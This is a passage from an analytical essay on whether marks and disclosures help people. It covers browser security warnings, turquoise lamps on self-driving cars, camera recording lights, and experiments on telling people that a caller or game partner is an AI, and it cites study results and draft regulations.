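The padlock and the company name were passive marks beside the page, and people could ignore them without doing anything. An interrupting warning replaces the page and makes people choose whether to go back or continue, which largely ensures that they notice it. Thompson and colleagues recommend that browsers rely more on such warnings, for example when an address looks suspiciously like that of a popular site.

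Egelman and colleagues (2008) compared passive warnings with interrupting ones by sending 60 people fake shopping emails that led to phishing sites. According to the summary in Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013), 90% of people who got a passive warning in Internet Explorer gave away their details, compared with 45% of those who got an interrupting one in the same browser. Nobody who saw Firefox's interrupting warning did so. The groups were small and the browser versions are obsolete, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

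Field data from a few years later show that most people heeded most warnings that interrupted their browsing. Akhawe and Felt recorded how users responded to more than 25 million such warnings in Chrome and Firefox in May and June 2013. Users turned back at 77% to 91% of warnings about malicious software and phishing. They turned back at 67% of warnings about faulty encryption in Firefox, but at 30% in Chrome.

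Part of that gap came from design. Firefox made people click three times to get past its warning and by default remembered their choice, while Chrome needed one click and showed the warning again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt also found signs that people paid less attention to warnings they saw more often. A follow-up, *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (Almuhimedi, 2014), tested six designs in Chrome over 130,754 displays, looking at pictures, extra steps and styling. Felt and colleagues attribute between a third and a half of the gap to design, and report that showing a version of Firefox's warning in Chrome raised adherence to 44%.

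They then rewrote Chrome's warning in plain English and made the safe choice a bright blue button. The option to continue to the site became a grey text link behind the word "Advanced". They call this "opinionated design", because someone who reads nothing can still see which choice the browser recommends. In a field test, 30.9% of users heeded the old warning and 58.3% heeded the new one, according to Felt's slides on the project. Only 32.1% heeded another version, which Help Net Security's *Browser security warning redesigned with partial success* calls a failed design. After the more effective version was released in Chrome 37, the share of ordinary users who heeded the warning rose from 37% to 62%.

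People's understanding of the warnings hardly improved. Felt and colleagues collected 7,537 survey responses on the wording and found that few people understood the threat, whichever browser's text they read. So people can act safely on a warning they don't understand, as the designers of the red radiation triangle hoped they would.

This only works when the safe action is nearly always the same, which is not the case for most uses of AI. Even in browsers, many encryption warnings are false alarms caused by badly configured websites, and the blue button steers people away from those sites too. Adherence rose by 25 percentage points, but the figures do not show whether people got any better at telling real attacks from false alarms.

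Interruption doesn't prevent habituation either. The permission warnings in the app store interrupted every installation, yet students went from refusing 87% of risky apps to refusing 55% within three weeks. A chatbot that stopped its users with a reminder before every answer would interrupt them far more often, whatever the reminder said. Interrupting only before risky steps, such as a payment or the release of medical records, would reduce the number of interruptions, but the software would have to recognise those steps reliably, because people would get no warning before any it missed.

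## Lights on self-driving cars and cameras: how bystanders respond

Pedestrians have less information than someone reading a browser warning. They see a turquoise lamp for a few seconds and may never have learned what the colour means. Drivers in the next lane are in the same position, and most of the experiments have tested drivers rather than pedestrians.

### A colour with no other meaning on the road

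The lamp is meant for driving systems at Level 3 and above on the six-level scale that engineers use. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3 the system does the driving in certain conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam, and the driver may look away until the car signals them to take over. Cars at Levels 4 and 5 do not need a human to take over, though Level 4 cars are limited to particular areas or conditions.

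The engineering body SAE International specifies the marker lamp for automated driving systems in J3134, a voluntary practice issued in May 2019 and revised in December 2025. J3134 covers the lamp's use, performance, installation and switching (SAE International, *Automated Driving System (ADS) Marker Lamp*, 2025).

Sources call the colour turquoise, cyan or blue-green. Electrek (2023) reported that Mercedes-Benz chose it because it is easy to see and because vehicle lights, traffic lights and emergency vehicles do not use it. Like the biohazard sign, the colour has no meaning at first, so people have to be taught what it means.

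Mercedes showed the idea of a self-driving light on a concept car in 2015 and tested turquoise lamps in California and Nevada between 2023 and 2025. Nevada also allowed them on production cars, starting with the 2026 EQS saloon. The Polish news site Interia reports in *Turkusowe światła obowiązkiem w autach. Mają jedno konkretne zadanie* that Mercedes has permission to test them throughout Germany, initially until July 2028.

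Police are one of the lamp's main audiences. A driver using a Level 3 system may legally do things that would get any other driver stopped, and the lamp lets an officer see that the system is driving. It can serve this purpose even if pedestrians never learn what the colour means.

### Four sets of rules, mostly drafts

In October 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed allowing, but not requiring, cyan lamps on self-driving cars. A car could have four to eight lamps, which would shine steadily, switch on and off together, and be lit only while nobody inside has to watch the road. NHTSA has not quantified any safety benefit and says it has too little information to require the lamps, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps*. Comments were due by 25 November.

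Potter points out in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode* that a driverless car without turquoise lamps would still be legal. Once people learn that the lamps mean a computer is driving, they may mistakenly assume that a car without them has a human driver.

Blue driving-assistance lights were widely used in China before its industry ministry banned carmakers from fitting them to new models, starting on 27 July 2026. In October the ministry published a draft standard that would bring back a blue-green lamp for cars at Level 3 and above and forbid it on all others, according to Xinhua's *国标拟新增自动驾驶系统标志灯要求 L2及以下禁用* (2026). The lamp would turn on automatically when the system took over and turn off when it stopped, and the driver could not control it by hand.

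The draft standard would take effect in January 2028. It is less clear whether Level 3 cars would have to carry the lamp, because National Business Daily's *智驾“小蓝灯”迎来国标，拟启用“蓝绿色”标志灯* (2026) combines "should" with a verb that usually means "to fit as an option".

Europe and Japan are working on rules for these lamps through the United Nations, whose vehicle regulations EU countries and Japan both apply. GTB's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), a September draft from an international group of lighting experts, sets out rules for the lamps "if fitted" and includes a tentative statement that countries may prohibit them. GTB's June technical specifications had made front and rear lamps mandatory, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks these negotiations.

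Japan has pushed for the regulation to be ready in time for the UN's wider rules on automated driving. In October 2025 it joined France in supporting lamps visible from every side, so that pedestrians as well as the police could see them, according to the session notes on *Automated Driving Systems Marker Lamp* (2025), a paper by the UN task force TF AVSR.

The lamps' stated aim is not always to prevent crashes. One proposal to the task force, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026), gives the aims as social acceptance, easier traffic management and enforcement, and smooth passage for emergency vehicles.

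### Who is driving, and what the car will do next

The turquoise lamp is an identity disclosure. It shows that a computer is driving, and it looks the same whether the car is about to stop or accelerate. Designers have tried other devices to show what the car is going to do, including strips of light that change as the car brakes, screens on the grille, and images projected onto the road.

A pedestrian waiting to cross mainly wants to know whether the approaching car will stop. A lamp showing that the car is driving itself helps only if the pedestrian already knows how such cars behave. A display could show directly whether the car will stop, but it applies only to that car. Someone who steps out because one car shows "walk" could still be hit by another in the next lane.

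*Evaluation of Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Communication Displays for Autonomous Vehicles* (Clamann, Aubert and Cummings, 2017) describes a US experiment in which pedestrians decided when they would cross in front of a van with a forward-facing display. Some versions of the display gave advice about crossing and others showed the van's speed. The pedestrians thought the displays would be useful, but mostly relied on the cues pedestrians have always used, such as the van's distance.

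Other results are more favourable. *Effects of Marking Automated Vehicles on Human Drivers on Highways* (Fuest, Feierle and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier studies in which displays improved encounters between pedestrians and automated cars and made people feel safer. It also cites studies in which pedestrians found the signals ambiguous or decided what to do by watching how the car moved.

Marks that show only whether a person or the car is driving have had less effect. Fuest and colleagues cite a study by Joisten and colleagues in which the gap in traffic that pedestrians would accept did not depend on whether the car was in manual or automated mode. In another, by Rodríguez Palmeiro, people who noticed a sign marking the car as automated felt less safe and more doubtful, but showed no measurable difference in how they crossed.

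China's draft would restrict displays much more than lamps. A car could show that it was driving itself, but apart from illuminated logos, its lights could not show text such as "after you", and their patterns could not form expressive faces or animals.

### A simulated motorway with a cyan strip

Fuest and colleagues recruited 40 people to drive a simulator in Munich and analysed results from 38, excluding two who felt sick. Each person drove in three motorway scenes, once with a cyan strip of light in the rear window of the automated car ahead and once without.

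The researchers chose scenes in which a law-abiding automated car would annoy people. In one, roadworks ended without a sign lifting the 60 km/h limit, so the car stayed at 60 while everyone else sped up to 100. In another, it left such large gaps in a traffic jam that other cars kept cutting in. In the third, it signalled to change lanes, but no gap was large enough for it to move over. If a mark helps drivers make sense of odd behaviour, it should have helped in these scenes.

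The table shows how often participants changed lanes to get past the automated car.

| Scene | Marked | Unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| End of roadworks | 27 of 37 | 24 of 38 |
| Traffic jam | 14 of 29 | 15 of 27 |
| Failed lane change | 16 of 36 | 15 of 36 |
| All three | 57 of 102 | 54 of 101 |

The figures were 56% with the mark and 53% without it. The mark also made no significant difference to how soon people overtook, how closely they followed, or how appropriate or disturbing they found the car's driving.

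Some of these comparisons could include only drivers who had changed lanes both with and without the mark, which left 11 in the traffic jam and nine in the failed lane change. With so few drivers, only a very large effect would have been detectable. The comparisons of following distance had more drivers, between 25 and 37 in each scene, but could still have missed a modest change.

Fuest and colleagues suggest that the strip added little because people could already tell from how the car drove that it was self-driving. An earlier German study they cite, by Kühn, Stange and Vollrath, supports this explanation. In that study, people's ratings did not depend on whether a car was marked correctly, marked wrongly or unmarked.

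Half the participants said they had behaved as usual in the simulator, but only 18% expected to drive normally around such a car on real roads. 24% said they would drive more carefully, and 16% said they would pay more attention. These predictions may still be right, since nobody can get hurt in a simulator, but people don't always do what they say they will.

### The gaps drivers take at junctions

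Pulling out of a side road is a better test than overtaking of whether a mark changes risky behaviour, because the driver has to judge whether an approaching car leaves enough time. Researchers call the shortest time a driver would accept the "critical gap".

The British transport research company TRL tested how 60 drivers responded to automated vehicles in a simulated part of Greenwich (*Driver responses to encountering automated vehicles in an urban environment*, 2017). At a junction, participants watched 20 vehicles pass at 20 mph, with gaps that grew from half a second to six and a half seconds, and crossed when they felt it was safe. Some vehicles had a roof sensor that marked them as automated. TRL mounted the sensor on a rack when it wanted the car to be easy to recognise, and directly on the roof when it did not.

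All the vehicles drove the same way, so any difference in how participants responded had to come from what they believed about the vehicles. Before driving, participants read a sheet about how self-driving cars behave and what they would look like.

TRL's participants pulled into smaller gaps when 80% of the traffic was automated than when 20% was. But they accepted no smaller gaps in front of an automated car than in front of a human-driven one. They may have formed an impression of the traffic as a whole rather than judging each car by its sensor. TRL also asked participants to overtake a slow vehicle while another approached in the faster lane. They typically let the other car pass first, whether or not it was automated, possibly because the sample included too many patient drivers.

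In a Dutch experiment, marking automated cars affected the gaps drivers chose, but whether the gaps were larger or smaller depended on how the marked cars drove. Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2022), in *How do the recognizability and driving styles of automated vehicles affect human drivers*, put 95 people in a simulator with three junctions where they had to give way. The automated cars were either recognisable or looked like the other cars, and some drove more assertively than others.

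Reddy, Raju and colleagues (2025) report in *Incorporating Behavioral Adaptation of Human Drivers in Predicting Traffic Efficiency* that the assertive cars in this set-up aimed to follow 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle in front, and the defensive ones 3.5 seconds. Participants drove on a motorway and a regional road before they reached the junctions, so they had time to see how the automated cars behaved.

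When drivers could recognise the self-driving cars, they waited for larger gaps before pulling out in front of them if the cars drove assertively than if they drove defensively. They did not do this in front of human-driven cars in the same traffic. When drivers could not recognise the self-driving cars, they were willing to accept smaller gaps in traffic with assertive cars than in traffic with defensive ones.

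This is the best evidence in the vehicle studies that a mark can help people calibrate their trust. Drivers seem to have learned how the marked cars behaved and given the more assertive ones more room. Without a mark, they could not tell which cars to be careful with. The benefit depends on marked cars behaving alike, though, and a standard lamp would look the same on a cautious robotaxi and an assertive saloon. When cautious and assertive cars carried the same mark in the experiment, drivers accepted smaller gaps than when all the marked cars were assertive.

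More cautious merging also delays traffic. When Reddy and colleagues put their drivers' choices into a model of a whole junction, recognisable assertive cars were among the causes of the longest delays on the side road. Earlier traffic models left out any adaptation by human drivers and so underestimated these delays by up to 75%.

Mercedes-Benz has tested the lamps on public roads in the United States and Germany. *ADS Marker Lamps*, the company's account of the work, concludes that the lamps did not impede traffic or create unnecessary risk for other road users, and that customers liked them. A road test is more realistic than a simulator, but Mercedes ran this one on its own fleet and wants permission to sell the lamps. Finding no unnecessary risk also does not show that the lamps make anyone safer.

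### Do drivers bully a car they know will brake?

The main argument against marking self-driving cars is that people will take advantage of them. The cars avoid collisions and obey the rules, so drivers and pedestrians who recognise one can cut in front of it or step into its path, confident that it will stop. TRL cites interviews in which members of the public said they could imagine "bullying" the cars, and a report in which people expected pranksters to keep jumping out in front of them.

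Two studies that Reddy and colleagues review come closest to supporting the fear. In a simulator experiment by Trende and colleagues (2019), drivers pulled out more often in front of recognisable automated cars than in front of human-driven ones, although both kinds of car drove similarly. The researchers had told the drivers that the automated cars would drive so as to avoid collisions. Soni and colleagues (2022) used a real car on a controlled course, marked to look automated but driven by a hidden human. People accepted smaller gaps in front of it, and even smaller gaps after hearing good things about automated cars.

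In the second study, people only indicated the last moment when merging would still be safe and did not have to act on their answer. Both results also depend on what people believed about the cars. Trende's drivers received information that practically told them they could pull out, which a lamp alone does not do.

Pulling out into a smaller gap is not necessarily bullying, either. At 50 km/h a car travels about 14 metres a second, so a driver who pulls out four seconds ahead of it instead of five leaves about 56 metres rather than 69. If the automated car can adjust gently, traffic flows better and the driver was right to trust it. Bullying means forcing the car to brake hard, relying on it to do so. The gap studies could not detect this because they did not count hard braking and near misses around marked and unmarked cars.

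Fuest and colleagues found little evidence that drivers take advantage of a car marked as automated. When asked about real traffic, 8% of participants said they would overtake the car quickly, and 6% said they would drive more riskily than usual because it makes no mistakes. More said they would take extra care. In the simulator, the mark had no measurable effect.

The same researchers asked German driving instructors about the signs on their cars, which have marked unusual drivers for decades. Of the 40 who gave usable answers, 52.5% preferred to drive without the sign and 27.5% with it. Some said other road users were less considerate or took more risks when they saw it, for example by cutting in too closely. Others said people honked less and made more allowances. The instructors volunteered their opinions in Facebook groups, so the percentages mean little, but the answers suggest that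 the sign can provoke some drivers and calm others.

China has the largest natural trial so far, though nobody has published figures from it. When the ministry stopped the blue lights, the country's automotive standards committee said other drivers were more likely to cut in on cars with the lights or follow them too closely (Internet Info Agency's *National Auto Standards Committee Proposes Regulating "Blue Lights" to Enhance Road Safety* (2026)). Zeng Qinglin, who runs the car brand Yijing, said some drivers cut in deliberately because they expect the system to brake, which startles the driver they cut in on (Sixth Tone's *Out of the Blue* (2026)).

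These accounts deserve some weight because they come from people who see many complaints, and because they describe the behaviour critics predicted. But neither the committee nor Zeng gives a count or compares the cars with similar ones whose lights were off. That comparison matters because driving-assistance systems often leave large gaps, which other drivers tend to move into whether or not the lights are on.

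Researchers cannot yet tell from ordinary road data whether people respond to a self-driving car's visible marks or to the way it drives. Reddy and colleagues describe several analyses of recordings by Waymo's driverless cars, whose bulky sensors make them easy to recognise. One found that people stopped 1.73 metres behind a Waymo at traffic lights, compared with 2.77 metres behind a human-driven car. Two others used the same recordings to study following at speed. One found that people kept closer to the Waymo, and the other found that they kept further back. Every Waymo was recognisable, so the analyses could not compare them with unmarked cars that drove the same way.

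The fear that drivers will take advantage of self-driving cars marked with a light is plausible but unproven, and most of the experiments tested people who had never encountered a self-driving car. Drivers exploit what they know about how a car behaves, and in cities with many robotaxis they are learning this whether or not the cars have a light.

### The public wants marks and the experts disagree

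Most people want these cars marked anyway. Jack Stilgoe and colleagues at University College London surveyed about 4,800 people in Britain for the Driverless Futures? project. Of these, 87% agreed that it must be clear to other road users when a vehicle is driving itself, and 4% disagreed. Among a smaller group of experts who answered the same question, 44% agreed and 28% disagreed.

Supporters of labels argue that people have a right to know when they are dealing with a machine, especially if its makers are still testing it on roads everyone has to use. They also say a label lets others give the car more room, as they do for a learner. Opponents reply that a label shifts responsibility onto everyone else, when the company should build a car that needs no special treatment. A label might also confuse people who don't know what the technology can do, or change how they behave around a test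 car and so distort what it learns. Volvo planned in 2016 to leave the cars in a British trial unmarked because it expected drivers to challenge marked ones.

Fuest and colleagues found a similar split in a small study. Although the mark had not affected their driving, 66% of participants wanted automated cars to carry one, mostly so they could judge the cars' behaviour more easily or adapt their own. Those against it said that an automated car was a normal road user, that it should not attract attention, or that people would abuse the mark.

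If the aim is to inform people, their wanting a mark is a reason to have one, whether or not they benefit from it. Regulators already take such wishes into account. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS vehicle marker lamps* (2025) reports that in April 2025 Japan presented the UN working party on vehicle lighting with a survey of drivers' opinions in Japan, the United States, Britain and Germany, and that the chair then encouraged the task force to go ahead with drafting a regulation.

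### When cars that cannot drive themselves light up too

The lamp is useful only if cars without automated driving do not display it, but in China such cars did. Economic Observer's *智驾小蓝灯要“变色”了* (2026) traces the trend to August 2022, when Li Auto's L9 became the first production model there with the light. XPeng, Xiaomi, NIO, BYD and others followed. Almost all of these cars had Level 2 systems, so a lit lamp meant that the driver still had to watch the road, the reverse of what J3134 intended.

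In a Chinese shopping mall, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith saw several manufacturers displaying Level 2 cars with turquoise lamps. In *Turquoise lamps on cars that cannot drive themselves*, Smith explains that a police officer who sees someone asleep behind a turquoise lamp needs to know whether that person should be driving, but if Level 2 cars also carry the lamp, the answer is "maybe no but also maybe yes".

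Suppose 1,000 cars with lit lamps pass an officer in a day, and only 20 are at Level 3, where the driver may look away. The lamp then correctly indicates that the driver may look away only 2% of the time. If a new rule limits the lamp to Level 3 and the number of those cars grows to 500, but 500 older Level 2 cars keep their lamps, that figure rises to half, and the officer still can't tell which drivers may look away. The browser padlock lost its value in much the same way once fraudulent websites had it too.

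The mistake can endanger other drivers, because someone who cuts in front of a Level 2 car thinking that it is driving itself may be relying on a human who is not paying attention. According to Huanqiu, people in the industry say the lamp also misleads some of the cars' own drivers, who believe the carmaker is responsible for a crash if the blue lamp is lit. In February 2026, China's highest court issued a guiding case that keeps drivers responsible when they use driving assistance.

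Wang Yu, of a Chinese industry association, told National Business Daily that the lamp should show who is responsible rather than show off a feature. The draft standard follows that principle by tying the lamp to Level 3 and not letting the driver switch it on or off. However, it cannot undo what people have already learned from existing lights. Carscoops' *China Is Banning The Turquoise Self-Driving Lights That Were Never Actually Legal* (2026) reports that hundreds of thousands of cars already carry them. In August, the ministry had not yet decided what to do about these cars. If they keep their lights, pedestrians will have to tell old blue lamps from new blue-green ones in traffic, and perhaps at night.

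Glare is a simpler problem that regulators can fix by limiting brightness. Caixin's *China Bans Assisted Driving Indicator Lights Amid Safety Concerns* (2026) cites light pollution among the reasons for the July ban. GTB's June specifications allow a front lamp up to 300 candela in daylight but only 125 after dark.

### Recording lights on webcams and glasses

A camera's recording light is another mark for people who may not control the device. They rely on it mainly when it is off, which is supposed to mean that nobody is filming.

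Even people sitting in front of a webcam often miss its light. For *Somebody's Watching Me?* (2015), Portnoff, Lee and colleagues switched on the webcam light while participants worked at a laptop. Only 45% noticed it while doing tasks on the computer, and 5% while working on paper in front of it. Participants noticed a larger symbol on the screen more often, but a passer-by has no screen to look at.

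Recording lights on smart glasses are even harder to notice. Meta's Ray-Ban glasses have a camera, an AI assistant and a small white light on the front that comes on during recording. A bystander has to spot the light on a stranger's face, possibly in bright sunlight, and know what it means. When the first version came out in 2021, Ireland's data protection regulator said Meta had not shown that it had tested the light thoroughly in the field. Bystanders also can't tell from the light what software does with the pictures afterwards, such as matching a face to a name.

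Owners can also have the light disabled. Meta designed the glasses not to record when something covers the light, but in 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that a hobbyist was disabling it for about $60 while leaving the camera working. Brocker and Checkoway showed in *iSeeYou* (2014) that software could also make the webcams in some older Apple computers record with the light off.

Suppose 100 people near you are wearing such glasses, ten are recording, and two of those ten have disabled the light. You would see 92 dark lights, and two of those wearers would be filming you. A dark light therefore lowers the chance that a given wearer is recording from 10% to about 2%. But the two who disabled their lights went to some trouble to film secretly, and a bystander who trusts the light is less likely to turn away from them.

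## Sales calls and cooperation games: being told at the outset that the other party is a machine

People can often recognise a self-driving car by its sensors or the way it drives, so they may learn little from a lamp. A voice on the phone offers far fewer clues. *RealityTest* (2026), a project of the UK's AI Security Institute, surveyed 503 people in Britain, and 62.6% said they had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI, mostly in customer service. In such settings, disclosure gives people new information, and experimenters can compare what they do with and without it.

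### A chatbot that offers work to truck drivers

YunYou Freight, a Chinese company that matches truck drivers with loads, uses a voice chatbot to call drivers and offer them work. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, randomly assigned 11,000 drivers to six versions of the call. In the plain version, the voice said it was the dispatcher, asked whether the driver still ran a certain route, and offered a load. A second version added an opening sentence saying the caller was the company's "AI customer service".

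Three more versions did not disclose the AI but added human-like interjections such as "mm-hmm", fillers such as "so, um", or both. The sixth disclosed the AI and used both interjections and fillers. The table shows approximate results for four of the versions, calculated from the estimates in Xu and colleagues' online appendix.

| Version of the call | Drivers who responded | Drivers willing to take the load |
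|---|---|---|
| Plain speech, no disclosure | 85% | 35% |
| Plain speech, disclosure | 74% | 36% |
| Human-like speech, no disclosure | 92% | 49% |
| Human-like speech, disclosure | 87% | 50% |

With plain speech, the disclosure cut responses by 11 percentage points, but it did not detectably reduce the share of all drivers who were willing to take the load. The margin of error for that share runs from a fall of about two points to a rise of about four. With human-like speech, the disclosure cut responses by only half as much, and again there was no detectable loss of willing drivers.

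The calls offered real work, but "willing" describes what drivers said on the phone, not whether they hauled anything. The disclosure was rather weak. The Chinese phrase literally means "intelligent customer service", and the next line still called the speaker the dispatcher, so some drivers may not have realised they were talking to a machine. Others may have recognised the plain voice as a machine without being told. The calls predate today's voice models, which are harder to recognise, since an earlier version of the paper, *Chatbots in Logistics*, dates from 2022.

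Drivers trusted the caller with more information when it used human-like speech, even though the loads were no better. About half of those who heard the plain call told the chatbot about themselves or their trucks, compared with 57% of those who heard both the disclosure and the human-like speech. A rule that requires only an opening disclosure therefore leaves a company free to offset it with human-like speech during the rest of the call. YunYou has since adopted the human-like speech.

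### An older result from selling by phone

The best-known experiment on disclosure found a much larger effect. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from a chatbot or a human worker. Both followed a tight script. The customers came from a financial services company, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a summary by the journal's publisher, INFORMS.

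When the company didn't tell customers that the caller was a chatbot, the chatbot sold as much as proficient staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff. Disclosing this at the start of the call reduced purchases by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt, and they thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

The fall was smaller among customers who had used AI before, and when the disclosure came later in the call. Luo and colleagues present late disclosure as a way for firms to limit the damage. It might also help customers judge the chatbot fairly, since they have already heard how it handles questions. But by then the sales pitch has already had most of its effect on them, and backing out is more awkward. A mark meant to let people decide how much to rely on the caller has to come before they start relying on it.

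The two experiments' results probably differ partly because truck drivers want loads, whereas someone who gets an unexpected sales call loses little by hanging up. People have also become far more used to talking to machines since 2019. People still cite the 80% figure in arguments about disclosure, but it comes from one company's customers and an earlier generation of chatbot.

### The same partner under two descriptions

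How people respond to a sales call depends on their feelings about both the caller and the product. Economists use games to separate the two. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) used a version in which each player earns 30 points if both cooperate and 17 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 37 and the other gets nothing. A player always earns more in a single round by defecting, but two players who keep cooperating earn far more over time than two who keep defecting.

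Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, had 698 people in the United States and Canada play at least 50 rounds of a cooperation game, some with another person and some with a bot. They told about half the players the truth about their partner and the rest the opposite. Some people therefore played with a human they believed to be a bot, which separates the effect of the description from the effect of the partner's real nature.

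Players cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with humans, mainly because cooperation between humans declined while the bots sustained it. But people cooperated about ten percentage points less with a partner described as a bot, whether or not the description was true. A bot that passed as human did better than a real human, but once people knew it was a bot, it did worse than a human whom players knew to be human, at least until late in the game, when cooperation between humans had fallen to the same level.

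Telling players that their partner was a bot reduced cooperation. It also reduced their earnings, because players who cooperated more tended to earn more. The description made no significant difference in the first round. The gap opened in the second, even among players whose partners had made the same opening move, so people seem to have given bots a chance at first, then responded less generously. As people defected more against openly described bots, the algorithm lowered its target payoff and became less likely to work towards mutual cooperation, which reduced cooperation further.

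Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also tried an honest alternative, telling another 190 players that their partner was a bot and that people tend to do better if they treat it like a human. These players cooperated no more than those told only that it was a bot.

Conversation may work better than advice. Anwar and Georgalos had 234 people play repeated games, most of them against GPT-5.2, and told them what they were playing against. Without chat, people cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds. One chat before each game raised this to 84%. When players could chat before every round, they cooperated about eight percentage points more with the AI than with a human. This difference was of borderline statistical significance and faded in later games.

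So people can still cooperate with a partner they have been told is a machine. But the experiment had no group that played a human without chatting, so we can't tell whether conversation removed a penalty for being a machine or whether there was none to begin with. It also had no group that played an AI disguised as a human, so we can't tell how much cooperation concealment might have added.

A larger study suggests that the penalty still applies to chatbots, at least between strangers who meet once. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), Dvorak and colleagues had more than 3,000 people play five kinds of game in which ChatGPT sometimes made the other player's choice. In a game where sending money meant trusting the partner to return some, 73% trusted a human and 62% trusted the AI. Petrova explains in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social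 games* (2026) that people expected the AI to be less trustworthy, although it tended to play generously.

People may also cooperate less with machines because they are more willing to exploit them. Anwar and Georgalos cite an experiment by Karpus and colleagues in which people expected an AI to be as cooperative as a human, yet cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. Better information could correct the mistaken distrust that Dvorak and colleagues found, but it would not change the behaviour of someone who knows the machine will cooperate and takes advantage of it.

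### A small average and a very wide spread

Results vary widely between experiments, so it helps to look at many together. The meta-analysis *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combines 440 results from 76,142 people on how consumers respond to AI compared with humans. On average, responses to AI were less favorable by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals vary (Cohen's *d* = −0.21). The average response to AI would sit at about the 42nd percentile of responses to a human, so the typical aversion is small.

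The 95% confidence interval for this average runs from −0.29 to −0.14, so the average is fairly certain to be negative. But this interval is little help to a company or regulator trying to predict the effect in a new setting. The true effect in a new, comparable setting would probably fall within the 95% prediction interval, which runs from −1.20 to +0.78.

The two intervals differ because the prediction interval includes real variation between settings. Its half-width is roughly 1.97 × √(0.25 + 0.0015), or 0.99. The 0.25 is the variance of true effects between studies, and the 0.0015 comes from uncertainty about the average. Adding thousands more participants would shrink the 0.0015, which is already negligible, but would barely change the 0.25. If the true effects follow a bell curve, people would respond better to the AI than to the human in about a third of settings.

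People responded worst to robots, at −0.83. Results published between 2015 and 2019 averaged −0.42, and those from 2020 onwards averaged −0.12. According to the abstract, aversion also shrinks as studies become more realistic, but this may not hold for field experiments. Field experiments supplied only 21 of the 440 results, and their average of −0.25 was no closer to zero than the other studies' average, though it is too imprecise to show a difference either way.

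Most of the studies in the meta-analysis also asked people to react to written descriptions of an AI and a human, often an expert. Few resembled YunYou's experiment, in which people received calls in the same voice, some with a disclosure and some without. The meta-analysis is therefore a good guide to how much attitudes vary, but it is less useful for predicting the effect of a disclosure on a particular phone line.

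### Are the people who hang up right?

Luo and colleagues attribute the lost sales to a subjective bias against machines, since the chatbot sold as well as skilled staff when customers did not know what it was. But a sale does not always serve the customer. If the company was offering a loan that a customer did not need, hanging up was the right decision, even if the reason was prejudice. An experimenter would have to vary the quality of the offer to test whether disclosure improves people's judgement.

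People also have sensible reasons to hang up on a competent machine. It can call thousands of people at almost no cost, so its call is weaker evidence that anyone thinks the offer suits you. And many people stay on the line with a human salesperson only to avoid being rude, which is less of a concern with a machine.

The truck drivers' behaviour fits this explanation. Disclosure reduced the number who responded but not the number willing to take a load, and among those who responded, the share willing to take one was 7.5 percentage points higher after a disclosure. The disclosure probably let drivers who were going to refuse anyway get off the phone sooner, rather than making the loads more attractive. If so, the drop in responses did little harm to the platform or the drivers.

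In the games, by contrast, distrust often lost players points. GPT-5.2 usually cooperated in the first round and then copied the other player's last move. Each of Anwar and Georgalos's games had an 80% chance of continuing after every round, so it lasted five rounds on average. Against a partner that always plays this way, someone who always cooperates can expect 150 points, while someone who always defects can expect 105, with 37 in the first round and 17 in each of the other four.

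The meta-analysis suggests that people respond partly to how well an AI performs and partly out of aversion to AI. Responses averaged −0.53 when the AI performed worse than the human, −0.23 when it performed equally well and −0.11 when it performed better, though the last estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. People who considered only performance would have no reason to mark down an AI that was just as good as the human.

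*Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) shows how a mark can help people get past this. In each round of its experiment, a player sent a question to each of two candidates, read their replies, and then either kept ten points or invested them in one of the candidates. The chosen candidate received triple the investment and decided how much to give back. Some candidates were people and others were bots running on GPT-4o. In the first study, where nobody knew that bots were taking part, the bots returned an average of 19 points and the humans 11.

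Players could have done very well by choosing the bots, whose messages were more than twice as long as the humans', but they chose humans and bots about equally often. They expected only 13.7 points from the bots and, by the last round, about four points too many from the humans. They had noticed that some candidates were generous but could not tell whether those were humans or bots, so they gave the humans credit for the bots' behaviour.

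In a second study, an icon showed whether each candidate was a human or a bot. Players avoided the bots at first. Over ten rounds they learned that the bots returned more and began to prefer them, though they still underestimated the bots somewhat. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in a fuller version with 975 participants. The label helped because it let players link a partner's behavior to whether it was a human or a bot, much as with the marked cars in the Dutch driving simulator.

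The players saw the results of their choices within minutes, and all the bots behaved similarly. But someone who gets one call about a pension may wait twenty years to find out whether the advice was good. Until then, they have no results to help them correct initial suspicion or misplaced confidence.

### What a firm gains by saying nothing

Firms care about the initial reaction because that is when they lose the sale. The headline of *Chatbots can help improve sales* (2020), a Fox School of Business news item from Luo's own university, includes the condition that the company doesn't reveal the chatbot.

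Suppose a firm makes 10,000 calls and earns $50 from each sale. If one call in ten leads to a sale when the firm doesn't disclose that the caller is a machine, and one in fifty when it does, the firm earns an extra $40,000 by not disclosing. With a 5% chance of getting caught, not disclosing is profitable on average unless exposure would cost the firm more than $800,000. A firm that would rather be honest also has to compete with rivals that don't disclose. A disclosure duty that regulators enforce on everyone removes much of that disadvantage, but firms that still employ people to make the calls keep their edge.

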